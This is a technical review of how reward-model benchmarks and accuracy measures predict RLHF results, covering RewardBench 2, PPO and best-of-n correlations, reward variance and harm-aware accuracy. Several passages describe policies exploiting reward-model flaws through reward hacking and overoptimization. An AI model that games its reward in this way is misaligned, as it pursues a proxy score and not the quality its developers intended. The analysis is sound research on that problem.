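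The score is the unweighted average over six domains: factuality, precise instruction following (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, focus and ties. Focus tests whether the reward model scores an answer to the question above an answer to a slightly different one. Ties covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these questions if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and gives the correct answers similar scores.

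For best-of-n, the developers had each of 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to prompts from seven standard tests. A reward model's benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with its average test result. Factuality was the benchmark's most predictive domain, and scores in the mathematics domain predicted mathematics and coding results especially well.

The correlation of 0.87 depends on the model that wrote the answers. The developers used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early-stage version of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They also tried stronger models but dropped them because too many of the 16 answers were correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference. The result therefore shows that the benchmark predicts best-of-n performance well when there is a lot to gain from choosing the right answer. The correlation is likely to be weaker for stronger models.

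### Nine good reward models with the same PPO result

The developers then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by PPO with 17 of their own reward models. Three were deliberately poor, trained on data with flipped labels. Five others differed from the policy in their base model or training prompts. The remaining nine were good models built from Tulu models and trained on data that included the PPO prompts. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests, and a version trained by DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3.

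| Benchmark score | Best-of-n result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but the PPO results span only 1.2. The paper does not give a correlation for these nine, but it follows from the table. The scores average 60.6 and the PPO results 60.06. Multiplying each score's deviation from its mean by the matching PPO deviation and adding up the products gives −4.77. The squared deviations add up to 282.4 for the scores and 1.22 for the PPO results, so

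r = −4.77 / √(282.4 × 1.22) = −0.26

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.5, so the correlation's negative sign is not meaningful. The correlation also doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant to PPO, because the benchmark clearly identifies reward models that will ruin a policy. Adding the three poor reward models, with scores of 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 and PPO results of 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, raises the correlation to 0.88.

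Among the nine reward models in this setup, higher scores stopped improving PPO results somewhere around 50. Even a perfect correlation between score and PPO result would have made only a 1.2-point difference across the nine, and much of that range is probably noise. The reward models with scores of 60.0 (PPO result 59.5) and 58.9 have the same listed base model, data and training settings, yet their PPO results differ by 0.8.

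The way the developers measured PPO also narrows the range. For each reward model, they tried several training settings and reported the best intermediate version of the policy. If a policy improved and then got worse through overoptimization, the reported result would be from before the decline. Two reward models could therefore get the same result even if one were much easier to exploit. This method is reasonable for a developer who can test a policy throughout training and stop in time, but it hides differences that would matter to someone who can't.

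Part of the gap between the "strong" correlation for best-of-n and the "weak" one for PPO arises because the first was measured on 113 reward models of very uneven quality and the second on a handful of good ones. Among the same nine reward models, the benchmark score has a correlation of 0.71 with the best-of-n result, but this falls to 0.35 without the lowest-scoring model.

### The lineage effect

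The five mismatched reward models had some of the highest benchmark scores, from 65.8 to 72.6, but the policies trained on them with PPO scored only 54.5 to 58.5. The top-scoring reward model also did best at best-of-n, yet PPO training with it raised the policy only 0.4 points above its starting level of 54.1. Training with a deliberately poor reward model, which scored 41.4 on the benchmark, improved the policy more.

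Three of the five mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. PPO with one of them scored 56.4, while PPO with two Tulu-based reward models among the nine, trained with the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs, scored 59.5 and 60.3. Changing the base model therefore lowered the PPO result by three to four points, even though it raised the benchmark score by about ten. The drop persisted when the developers weakened the KL penalty. The other two mismatched reward models started from Tulu but were trained only on preference data with different prompts. Their PPO results dropped less, to 57.0 and 58.5.

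"Lineage" here refers only to differences in later training, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The developers didn't test less closely related models, because PPO is hard to set up when the reward model and the policy split text into different tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model and a policy can be a bad match even when they share a base model, but not how the drop in performance grows as the models become less closely related.

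The cause is also unclear. The developers found that reward models slightly favor answers from their own base model or its relatives. But all the answers in PPO come from the policy, so a fixed bonus for Tulu-like text would raise every score equally and have no effect on training. A Llama-based reward model might instead pull the policy towards Llama's style at the expense of content, though the experiment doesn't test this.

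The original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations also rate the mismatched reward models highly, so switching to one of them would not have helped. Across the 17 reward models, their scores correlate with *RewardBench 2* scores at 0.89 to 0.97. *RewardBench 2* advises against simply downloading the top-ranked reward model for PPO and suggests applying that model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage instead.

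Other research suggests that *RewardBench 2* can be a poor guide for policy-gradient training, even when used only to rank reward models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found that accuracy on the benchmark correlated negatively with the trained policy's gain in true reward. Accuracy on prompts and answers closer to the training data predicted the gain much better.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

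Many newer reward models are generative: they are language models that read two answers, write a comparison and then give a verdict. Researchers can therefore check the reasons as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. One answer is comforting and uses a bulleted list, while the other is clinical and tells the user to practice more. A reward model that prefers the first because lists are easy to scan reaches the right verdict for a bad reason. A policy trained with that reward model may learn to write lists instead of showing empathy.

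Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of two generative reward models that had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written explanations, RRM-32B's accuracy was 74.7% and Qwen3-14B's was 74.1%. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the scores of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of science, coding and instruction following, while the other policy's scores kept improving.

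Gemini 3 Pro then compared each reward model's reasons with a reference explanation. Among RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 59.0% had unsound reasons, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The paper's fidelity score, the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and sound reasons, is 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B, although the two models are almost equally accurate.

Across the paper's reward models, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.366 with the trained policy's average test result, and fidelity correlated at 0.947. These figures appear to come from only seven reward models, and RRM-32B's collapsed policy is far from the rest. The paper gives full results for six of the seven, so the correlations can be recomputed without RRM-32B.

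| Benchmark | Accuracy, as reported | Fidelity, as reported | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations (votes) | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better than accuracy on all three benchmarks, but accuracy no longer looks weak. Most of the large gap between them comes from one reward model with ordinary accuracy and a very bad result. Detecting such a model is valuable, and fidelity did detect it, but seven reward models are too few to establish that fidelity is a nearly perfect predictor.

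The remaining advantage depends heavily on two reward models that Lai and colleagues trained to give sound reasons. These produced the two best policies, which averaged 59.7 and 61.7, up from 53.9 before training. Lai and colleagues had also trained the two reward models on reference explanations that Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled, the same kind that the fidelity score uses. The policies may have been better because the reward models' reasons were sounder, or because a stronger model had provided more detailed training data.

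When Lai and colleagues rewarded the 14-billion-parameter model only for correct verdicts, its fidelity on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy trained with it scored slightly higher, at 59.4 instead of 59.1. The same training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's fidelity by about a point and produced a slightly worse policy. The differences are small, but in both cases fidelity and policy quality changed in opposite directions.

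### Personal preferences

The link is looser still in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a reward model can tell what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two generally good answers, one that meets the user's stated needs and one that ignores them. Even the best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area.

Ma and colleagues checked the benchmark with six reward models and a small policy of 0.5 billion parameters. A larger language model graded the policy's answers against each user's needs. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and these grades was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14, and Ma and colleagues conclude that theirs is a "faithful predictor". With only six reward models, though, a Spearman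 correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual level. Ma and colleagues defend the small sample by noting that each accuracy figure is based on about a thousand pairs in each subject area, but this makes the accuracy figures precise without adding reward models to the comparison.

InternLM2-1.8B accounts for most of the disagreement. It had the lowest accuracy of the six reward models but produced the second-best policy in both tests. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.70 for best-of-n and 0.90 for PPO. There is no good reason to exclude it, since the test is meant to find such cases. But removing one model changes the correlations so much that six are too few to support a firm conclusion.

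*PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, has a similar problem. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.633 for *RewardBench 2*. The reported significance levels imply a sample of nine reward models, and swapping two of them in one ranking could account for the difference. The best-of-n results also measured only how similar the wording of the selected answers was to that of real counsellors' answers.

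### The case against training as the test

All these studies judge a benchmark by how well it predicts the trained policy's performance. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, object, much as Pan and colleagues do, that this performance depends on how well the training went as well as on the reward model, so a good reward model may look bad. They add that a bad one may look good because the policy exploits its flaws to collect a high reward. This second problem arises only if the same flawed model scores the trained policy, and the benchmark studies avoided it by using human votes, standard tests or a separate grader.

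A reward model can be about equally accurate in several areas, yet training with it can improve a policy in one area and make it worse in others. Ma and colleagues trained a policy by PPO with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, whose accuracy was between 67% and 72% on lifestyle, arts and society questions. The trained policy scored 0.361 on lifestyle, far above the untrained policy's 0.148, but only 0.043 on arts and 0.022 on society, well below the untrained policy. Ma and colleagues had set the KL penalty to zero, so the low scores may be due as much to the training as to the reward model.

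Which reward model produces the better policy can also depend on when the policy's training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter generative reward model that had received special training with an off-the-shelf one. Both reasoned before giving a verdict. The policy trained with the first model peaked at a rating of 803, higher than the other policy ever reached, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542.

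Repeating each run with different settings and random seeds would separate the two influences, but training is expensive. Frick and colleagues tested only nine reward models because they could not afford more. But a developer who plans to use PPO needs a reward model that works despite PPO's instabilities. If an accurate reward model makes training fragile, the failed run is useful information about it. The objection is strongest when a single run is used to judge the reward model in general.

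### Ranking reward models without training on them

Wang and colleagues propose a way to test reward models without training a policy on each one. They build a series of policies that are known to get steadily better, then check whether the reward model ranks them in the right order. They call the resulting score the policy preference alignment coefficient (PPAC).

The method starts from pairs of recorded behavior, such as two attempts by a simulated robot, with one in each pair marked as better. It assumes that all the better attempts come from an expert who acts optimally under the unknown true reward, and that all the worse ones come from a single weaker policy.

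An imitation-learning algorithm first uses the expert's attempts to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and then following the expert. A starting policy learns to copy the worse attempts. The method then improves this policy in small steps. Each step multiplies the probability of every action by

exp((Q(s, a) − average Q under the current policy) / α)

and rescales the results. This is the same reweighting as in RLHF with a KL penalty, with α in the role of λ and the expert's estimated values in place of the reward model's scores. Wang and colleagues prove that if the estimate of Q is exact, every step improves the policy under the true reward until it matches the expert.

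The method picks K policies from this series, spread evenly from worst to best. It runs each policy several times from the same starting situation, adds up the candidate reward model's rewards, and ranks the policies by their totals. PPAC is the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the known order, averaged over starting situations. With five policies, a reward model that swaps the best two and ranks the rest correctly scores 0.9. The series has to be built only once, so testing another reward model requires only the scoring.

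Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on a grid world, where an agent must fetch a key and open a door, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They wrote five rewards by hand for each: the true reward, a transformed version with the same best policy, two versions with a bonus for an unrelated goal (one small and one large), and an uninformative reward. They also scored each reward with an older measure, the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC), which checks only whether a reward ranks better attempts above worse ones.

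| Reward | Grid world, TAC | Grid world, PPAC | HalfCheetah, TAC | HalfCheetah, PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Transformed true reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Uninformative | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

Every reward except the uninformative one got a perfect TAC score, because telling an expert from a mediocre agent is easy. PPAC ranked the rewards in the intended order because it also tests whether they can distinguish policies that are close in quality.

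The experiment doesn't yet show that PPAC can replace training. Wang and colleagues based the order of the five rewards on how they had written them, and their main results don't include policies trained on those rewards. The results therefore show that PPAC agrees with their expectations about which rewards are worse, but not that it predicts how a trained policy will perform. They also didn't test PPAC on language models, where the assumption of a single optimal expert would be hard to defend because preferred answers can come from many models. In Chatbot Arena, they come from 20.

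Scores of this kind may also need more data than the experiment suggests. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used TAC to filter candidate rewards for agents in a racing game, with preferences from a vision-language model. TAC needed about 100 labelled preferences to predict well above chance which trained agents that model would prefer. PPAC also relies on an estimate of Q, and Wang and colleagues warn that too few comparisons make this estimate unreliable and undermine the guarantee that each policy improves on the last.

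They also acknowledge that a high score is evidence of a reward model's quality only for the kinds of behavior the data cover. The policies in the series range from mediocre to expert, so they may not include the strange behavior that an optimizer would discover. The Mirage reward in Gleave and colleagues' maze, which overrated a spot far from the goal, could also pass this test if none of the ranked policies went there.

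## A perfectly accurate reward model that trains slowly

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (EMNLP 2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained language models to answer questions, rewarding relevance, factuality and completeness. Moderately accurate reward models led to better language models than highly accurate ones did. Overoptimization doesn't obviously explain this, since a more accurate reward model should usually be harder to exploit.

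Razin and colleagues offered a possible explanation a year later. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy very slowly if it gives very similar scores to the answers the policy usually writes. They proved that this can happen and produced it in an experiment, but they didn't test Chen and colleagues' reward models.

### Reward variance

Reward variance measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers that a particular policy is likely to write. For a given prompt, let r(y) be the score of answer y, and let V be the average score of the policy's answers. The reward variance is the average of (r(y) − V)² over answers sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers.

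Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of these gaps, so dividing all scores by 100 leaves accuracy unchanged but divides the variance by 10,000. Variance also depends on the policy, because a large gap between two answers adds little variance if the policy rarely produces one of them.

The link to training speed is easiest to see in a simplified policy that stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(logit). At the start of training, when the KL penalty has no effect yet, policy-gradient training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

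π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability. Answers with above-average scores become more likely, and common answers change fastest. The average reward then rises at a rate equal to the sum of π(y)²(r(y) − V)² over all answers. Since no probability exceeds 1, this sum is at most the sum of π(y)(r(y) − V)², which is the reward variance. If the variance is close to zero, so is the initial speed of learning.

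### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Decent | 49.95% | 0.5 | −0.99 | 1 |
| Wrong | 49.95% | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B ranks the decent answer above the excellent one, so its accuracy is 67%. But the policy almost always gives the decent answer or the wrong one, and model A scores these only 0.01 apart. Model A's reward variance is 0.004, while model B's is about 1.

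Under model A, the logit of the decent answer rises at a rate of 0.0015, compared with 0.50 under model B. The average true reward rises 200 times as fast under B (0.25) as under A (0.00125). Model A's scores already span the whole scale, so stretching them further would take them outside it. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation would help, but A would still be about 13 times slower, because most of the variance in its scores comes from an answer that the policy almost never writes.

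Model A produces the better policy if training lasts long enough. The best policy under model A always gives the excellent answer, while the best policy under model B always gives the decent one, which has a true reward of 0.5.

### How training time grows as variance falls

A small gradient at the start would matter little if it soon grew. Razin and colleagues ruled this out by showing that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the training objective are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly. Their main theorem covers any policy that writes text one token at a time. The time t needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a chosen amount satisfies

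t ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is averaged over the training prompts and measured on the starting policy's answers. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time, and cutting it to a thousandth multiplies the minimum by ten. For the simplified policy with one logit per answer, the exponent is −1/2, so the minimum grows faster as the variance shrinks.

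The theorem shows how training time scales with variance, but it is little help in predicting how long training actually takes. Calculating the constant C involves dividing by 8L², where L is the maximum answer length in tokens. For the 512-token limit in the experiments, 8L² is about 2.1 million, which makes the guaranteed minimum training time very short. C also depends on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, which could grow during training and offset low variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their experiments show no sign of it. The proof also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, while real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

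A second theorem compares two reward models, using the simplified policy. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains much faster. The second model gives its top score to one good answer and ranks the others in reverse order. Its training time is at most proportional to 1 divided by that answer's starting probability. This probability is tiny for any single long answer from a language model, so the second model is fast only compared with the first.

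The full version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracy levels, so at nearly every level some reward models train a policy quickly and others train it slowly. This means the theorem also doesn't imply that accurate reward models tend to train policies slowly.

Razin and colleagues' bound shows that learning is slow when reward variance is low, but it doesn't guarantee that learning is fast when variance is high. *MMR1* (2025), a project on training models to reason about images and text, gives a result in that direction. For REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement from training on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The project uses this result to choose training prompts. However, the improvement is in the reward used for training, so the result doesn't guarantee real improvement if that reward is wrong.

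### Reward models trained on different answers

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. They used 80% of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to train the reward models and the rest to train the policy.

Five of the reward models differed only in their training pairs. The two answers in each pair came from the starting policy for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, and from UltraFeedback for the rest. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. Razin and colleagues made a sixth model by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. This model is perfectly accurate because the scaling preserves the order of the answers to each prompt.

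| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Constructed perfect model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Razin and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts. The reward variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of a model's total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, this share is only about a quarter, and the rest comes from differences between prompts. Those differences don't help training here, because the algorithm, RLOO, compares each answer only with another answer to the same prompt.

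Training on the constructed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. During the first couple of epochs, the policy also gained more true reward from training on a proxy with higher variance than from training on the unaltered true reward.

Reward variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, which in this setup covered half of the training prompts, while on-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.283. The best predictor, at 0.940, was the average of reward variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of pairs. This makes sense because variance predicts how fast the proxy reward rises, and accuracy affects how much of that rise carries over to the true reward.

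The rank correlations that Razin and colleagues report have values that are possible only if they compared six reward models, presumably the five trained ones and the constructed one. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.834 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. Four repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B gave much weaker correlations for variance.

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
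|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled differently | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |

The combined measure works better than variance alone, except in the last experiment. Razin and colleagues attribute that exception to the similar variances of the five trained reward models. They explain that the policy had already learned from UltraFeedback's answers, so on-policy and off-policy pairs looked alike.

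The negative correlation for accuracy in the first row depends on the constructed model, which was deliberately built to separate accuracy from reward variance. Among the five trained models in that experiment, on-policy accuracy and reward variance have a correlation of 0.999, calculated from the table of reward models. A developer choosing among those five by on-policy accuracy would therefore pick the same model as one choosing by variance. The experiment shows that accuracy can fail in this way, but not how often it does among ordinary reward models.

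Off-policy accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a reward model worked in training. Of the five reward models, the one trained entirely on on-policy pairs had the lowest off-policy accuracy, yet the reward it assigned rose the most during training. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization.

### A different best reward model for each policy

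Reward variance depends on the policy, so which reward model is best can also depend on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, and each of two reward models gives a high score to only one of them. A policy that often gives the first answer will learn quickly from the model that rewards it. The other model gives the same score to nearly everything this policy writes, so the policy learns almost nothing from it. The reverse is true for a policy that usually gives the second answer. Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

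They also trained six policies with four public reward models whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The table shows the gain in true reward, averaged over three runs. "SFT" marks policies that Razin and colleagues had first trained to imitate UltraFeedback answers, and "Instruct" marks Meta's instruction-tuned versions.

| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
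|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

Each of the three smallest policies had a different best reward model, although the top two for Pythia-1B were within the margin of error. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score came first for all three larger policies, but its lead on the last policy was too small to be meaningful.

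A reward model's rank depends on the training algorithm as well as the policy, which makes a universal leaderboard even harder to defend. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B SFT with RLOO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B had a clear lead, but with GRPO all four reward models were within the margin of error.

RM-Gemma-2B shows that high reward variance alone is not enough either. It had the highest reward variance for every policy and always produced the largest rise in its own reward. But it was the least accurate on the policies' answers and never produced the largest gain in true reward.

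### When accuracy still matters

Razin and colleagues find an advantage for less accurate reward models only in short training runs, which are common in practice, and they do not argue against accuracy. With longer training, true reward levels off sooner when a policy is trained on a proxy, and it may fall. Accurate reward models also usually reach a given level of true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

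Perfect accuracy is always optimal in best-of-n, because a perfectly accurate reward model ranks the n candidates in the same order as the true reward. It therefore always selects the best one, however close together the scores are. In the three-answer example, model A would be ideal for best-of-n, while model B would return a decent answer even when an excellent one was available.

Two reward models can thus be equally good for best-of-n and have very different effects in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives another example, in which the cause is reward hacking rather than slow learning from low variance. Three types of reward model did about equally well when selecting answers for 500 prompts, but policies trained by PPO with two of them quickly got worse.

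In Razin and colleagues' preliminary tests, multiplying all the scores by a constant to raise their low variance did not change the pattern. They note that when the true gradient is small, an estimate from a few sampled answers may be mostly noise, which the multiplication also amplifies. They suggest sampling more answers per prompt or training reward models to score good and bad answers further apart, but leave open which method is best.

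Rescaling each prompt's scores separately might do better. Standard GRPO does this by dividing the scores of a prompt's sampled answers by their standard deviation. This should cancel the 0.001 factor by which the constructed perfect model multiplies the true rewards on half the prompts. Razin and colleagues used GRPO only with the public reward models, so the main experiment doesn't show whether a perfectly accurate model would also train slowly under it.

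### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Variance reduces a reward model's scores to one number, so it can't show which mistakes matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss, Razin and colleagues, April 2026) sorts a reward model's errors by their effect on policy-gradient training. The analysis considers a single prompt and, in its simplest form, uses the same rule as above: an answer's logit changes at the rate π(y) × (r(y) − V).

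An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is below the policy's average. For example, if the average is 0 and a bad answer gets −0.9 instead of −0.3, training makes the answer less likely either way. The error does matter if the answer is actually the best one, because scoring it below average prevents the policy from learning it.

Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives are also harmless, at least for a while, because the rule multiplies each answer's influence by its probability. This is compatible with Fluri and colleagues' proof that a few overrated, rare answers can lead to the worst possible policy, because that proof is about the policy that fully optimizes the reward, while Shang and colleagues consider training for a limited time. Shang and colleagues' guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. In the simplest setting, with rewards wrong by up to 2, the策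 policy is guaranteed to stay within 1% of the one trained on the true reward for one unit of time if the affected answers start with a combined probability below about 5 in 10 million. For two units of time, that probability has to be below about 2 in 100 billion.

The helpful errors are the most surprising. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible answers. The best answer had a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, while a mediocre one had a true reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 50%. The other three each had a true reward of −1 and shared the remaining 45%. They trained the policy once on the true reward and once on an altered version that gave the mediocre answer −1. The values below come from applying the rule at the start of training.

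| | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 100% | 70% |
| Reward variance | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Change in the mediocre answer's logit | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Change in the best answer's logit | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Relative change in the best answer's probability | −8.5% | +12.2% |
| Change in average true reward | +0.23 | −0.01 |

With the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's because the policy gives the mediocre answer more often. The best answer becomes less likely even though its logit is rising. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and the gradient nearly vanishes because there is little variation left. With the altered reward, the policy moves straight toward the best answer.

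The true reward scores higher here on both accuracy and reward variance, yet training on the altered reward reaches the best answer sooner. Variance correctly predicts the first steps, when training on the true reward brings quick gains and training on the altered one brings a slight loss. It doesn't predict that the quick gains will stall.

Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts with a low enough probability p. Escaping from the mediocre answer takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13), while training with the altered reward takes at most on the order of 1/p. The difference grows without limit as p shrinks, but the ratio grows very slowly. Ignoring constants, the proof guarantees a tenfold slowdown only if p is one in ten trillion or less. The actual slowdown may be larger.

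The delay also depends on how much the two answers have in common. The proof of a long delay assumes that the answers are unrelated, but in a language model, making one answer more likely usually makes similar answers more likely too. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it may not delay learning the best one. If training on the two answers moves the parameters in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the best answer.

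A reward model can make two kinds of harmful error. The familiar one is to score a bad answer above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. The other is to score a common bad answer above the policy's average but below the best answer. The policy can then stall on the bad answer, just as it stalls on a mediocre one.

Shang and colleagues also found signs of stalling in real language models. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the policy trained with partial credit sometimes learned only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both in about half of the runs in this setting and neither in the rest. For some other pairs of instructions,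 the policy trained with partial credit learned both, even though it was much more likely to follow one than the other at the start.

### Harm-aware accuracy

This sorting suggests a way to improve preference accuracy. Harm-aware accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer scores below the average V of the policy's own answers, since training is unlikely to make that answer more common. A pair counts as correct when

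r(worse answer) < max(r(better answer), V)

Suppose V is 0.4 and a reward model scores the better answer 0.1 and the worse one 0.3. This ranking is an error under plain accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If V were 0.2, it would be an error under both. Shang and colleagues estimated V from ten sampled answers per prompt, which takes little compute compared with training.

They tested the measure with four policies and 13 reward models, training each combination three times with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. The rank correlations below can be recomputed from the published results. The last two columns show how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on each kind of accuracy.

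| Policy | Correlation, plain | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, plain | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

For both Llama policies, harm-aware accuracy ranks the best of the 13 reward models first, while plain accuracy ranks a different one first. But the best model is the same for both policies, so the two successes are not independent. Harm-aware accuracy also ranks that model first for OLMo, where it is one of the worst.

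On Qwen, the two measures agree almost exactly. This policy had no instruction training, and its answers probably score so low on average that the worse answer in a test pair almost never scores lower, which leaves almost no errors to discount. Harm-aware accuracy can therefore add little for weak policies.

With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, and none of the eight correlations does. Shang and colleagues describe reliable evaluation as an open problem. They suspect that rankings contain too little information about the true reward, no matter how the errors are counted. They tried giving less weight to pairs the policy was unlikely to generate, as their analysis would suggest, but this did not consistently help.

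Neither measure predicted how differently InternLM2-1.8B would affect the four policies. This reward model, which also broke the pattern in Ma and colleagues' benchmark of personal preferences, ranked 82.8% of the pairs correctly, close to the middle of the group. It produced the best of the 13 results on OLMo, a gain of 0.281, and the worst on Llama-3.2-3B, a gain of 0.220. On the other two policies, training with it lowered the true reward, by 0.97 on Qwen and by 1.95 on Llama-3.2-1B, where a GPT-4 model preferred the trained policy's answers to the original ones less than 1% of the time. The results varied little among the three training runs, so bad luck in a single run doesn't explain them. Harm-aware accuracy was nearly the same on OLMo (85.4%) and Llama-3.2-1B (85.0%), even though the true reward rose on one and fell sharply on the other.

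## Answer checkers that score well and then fail in training

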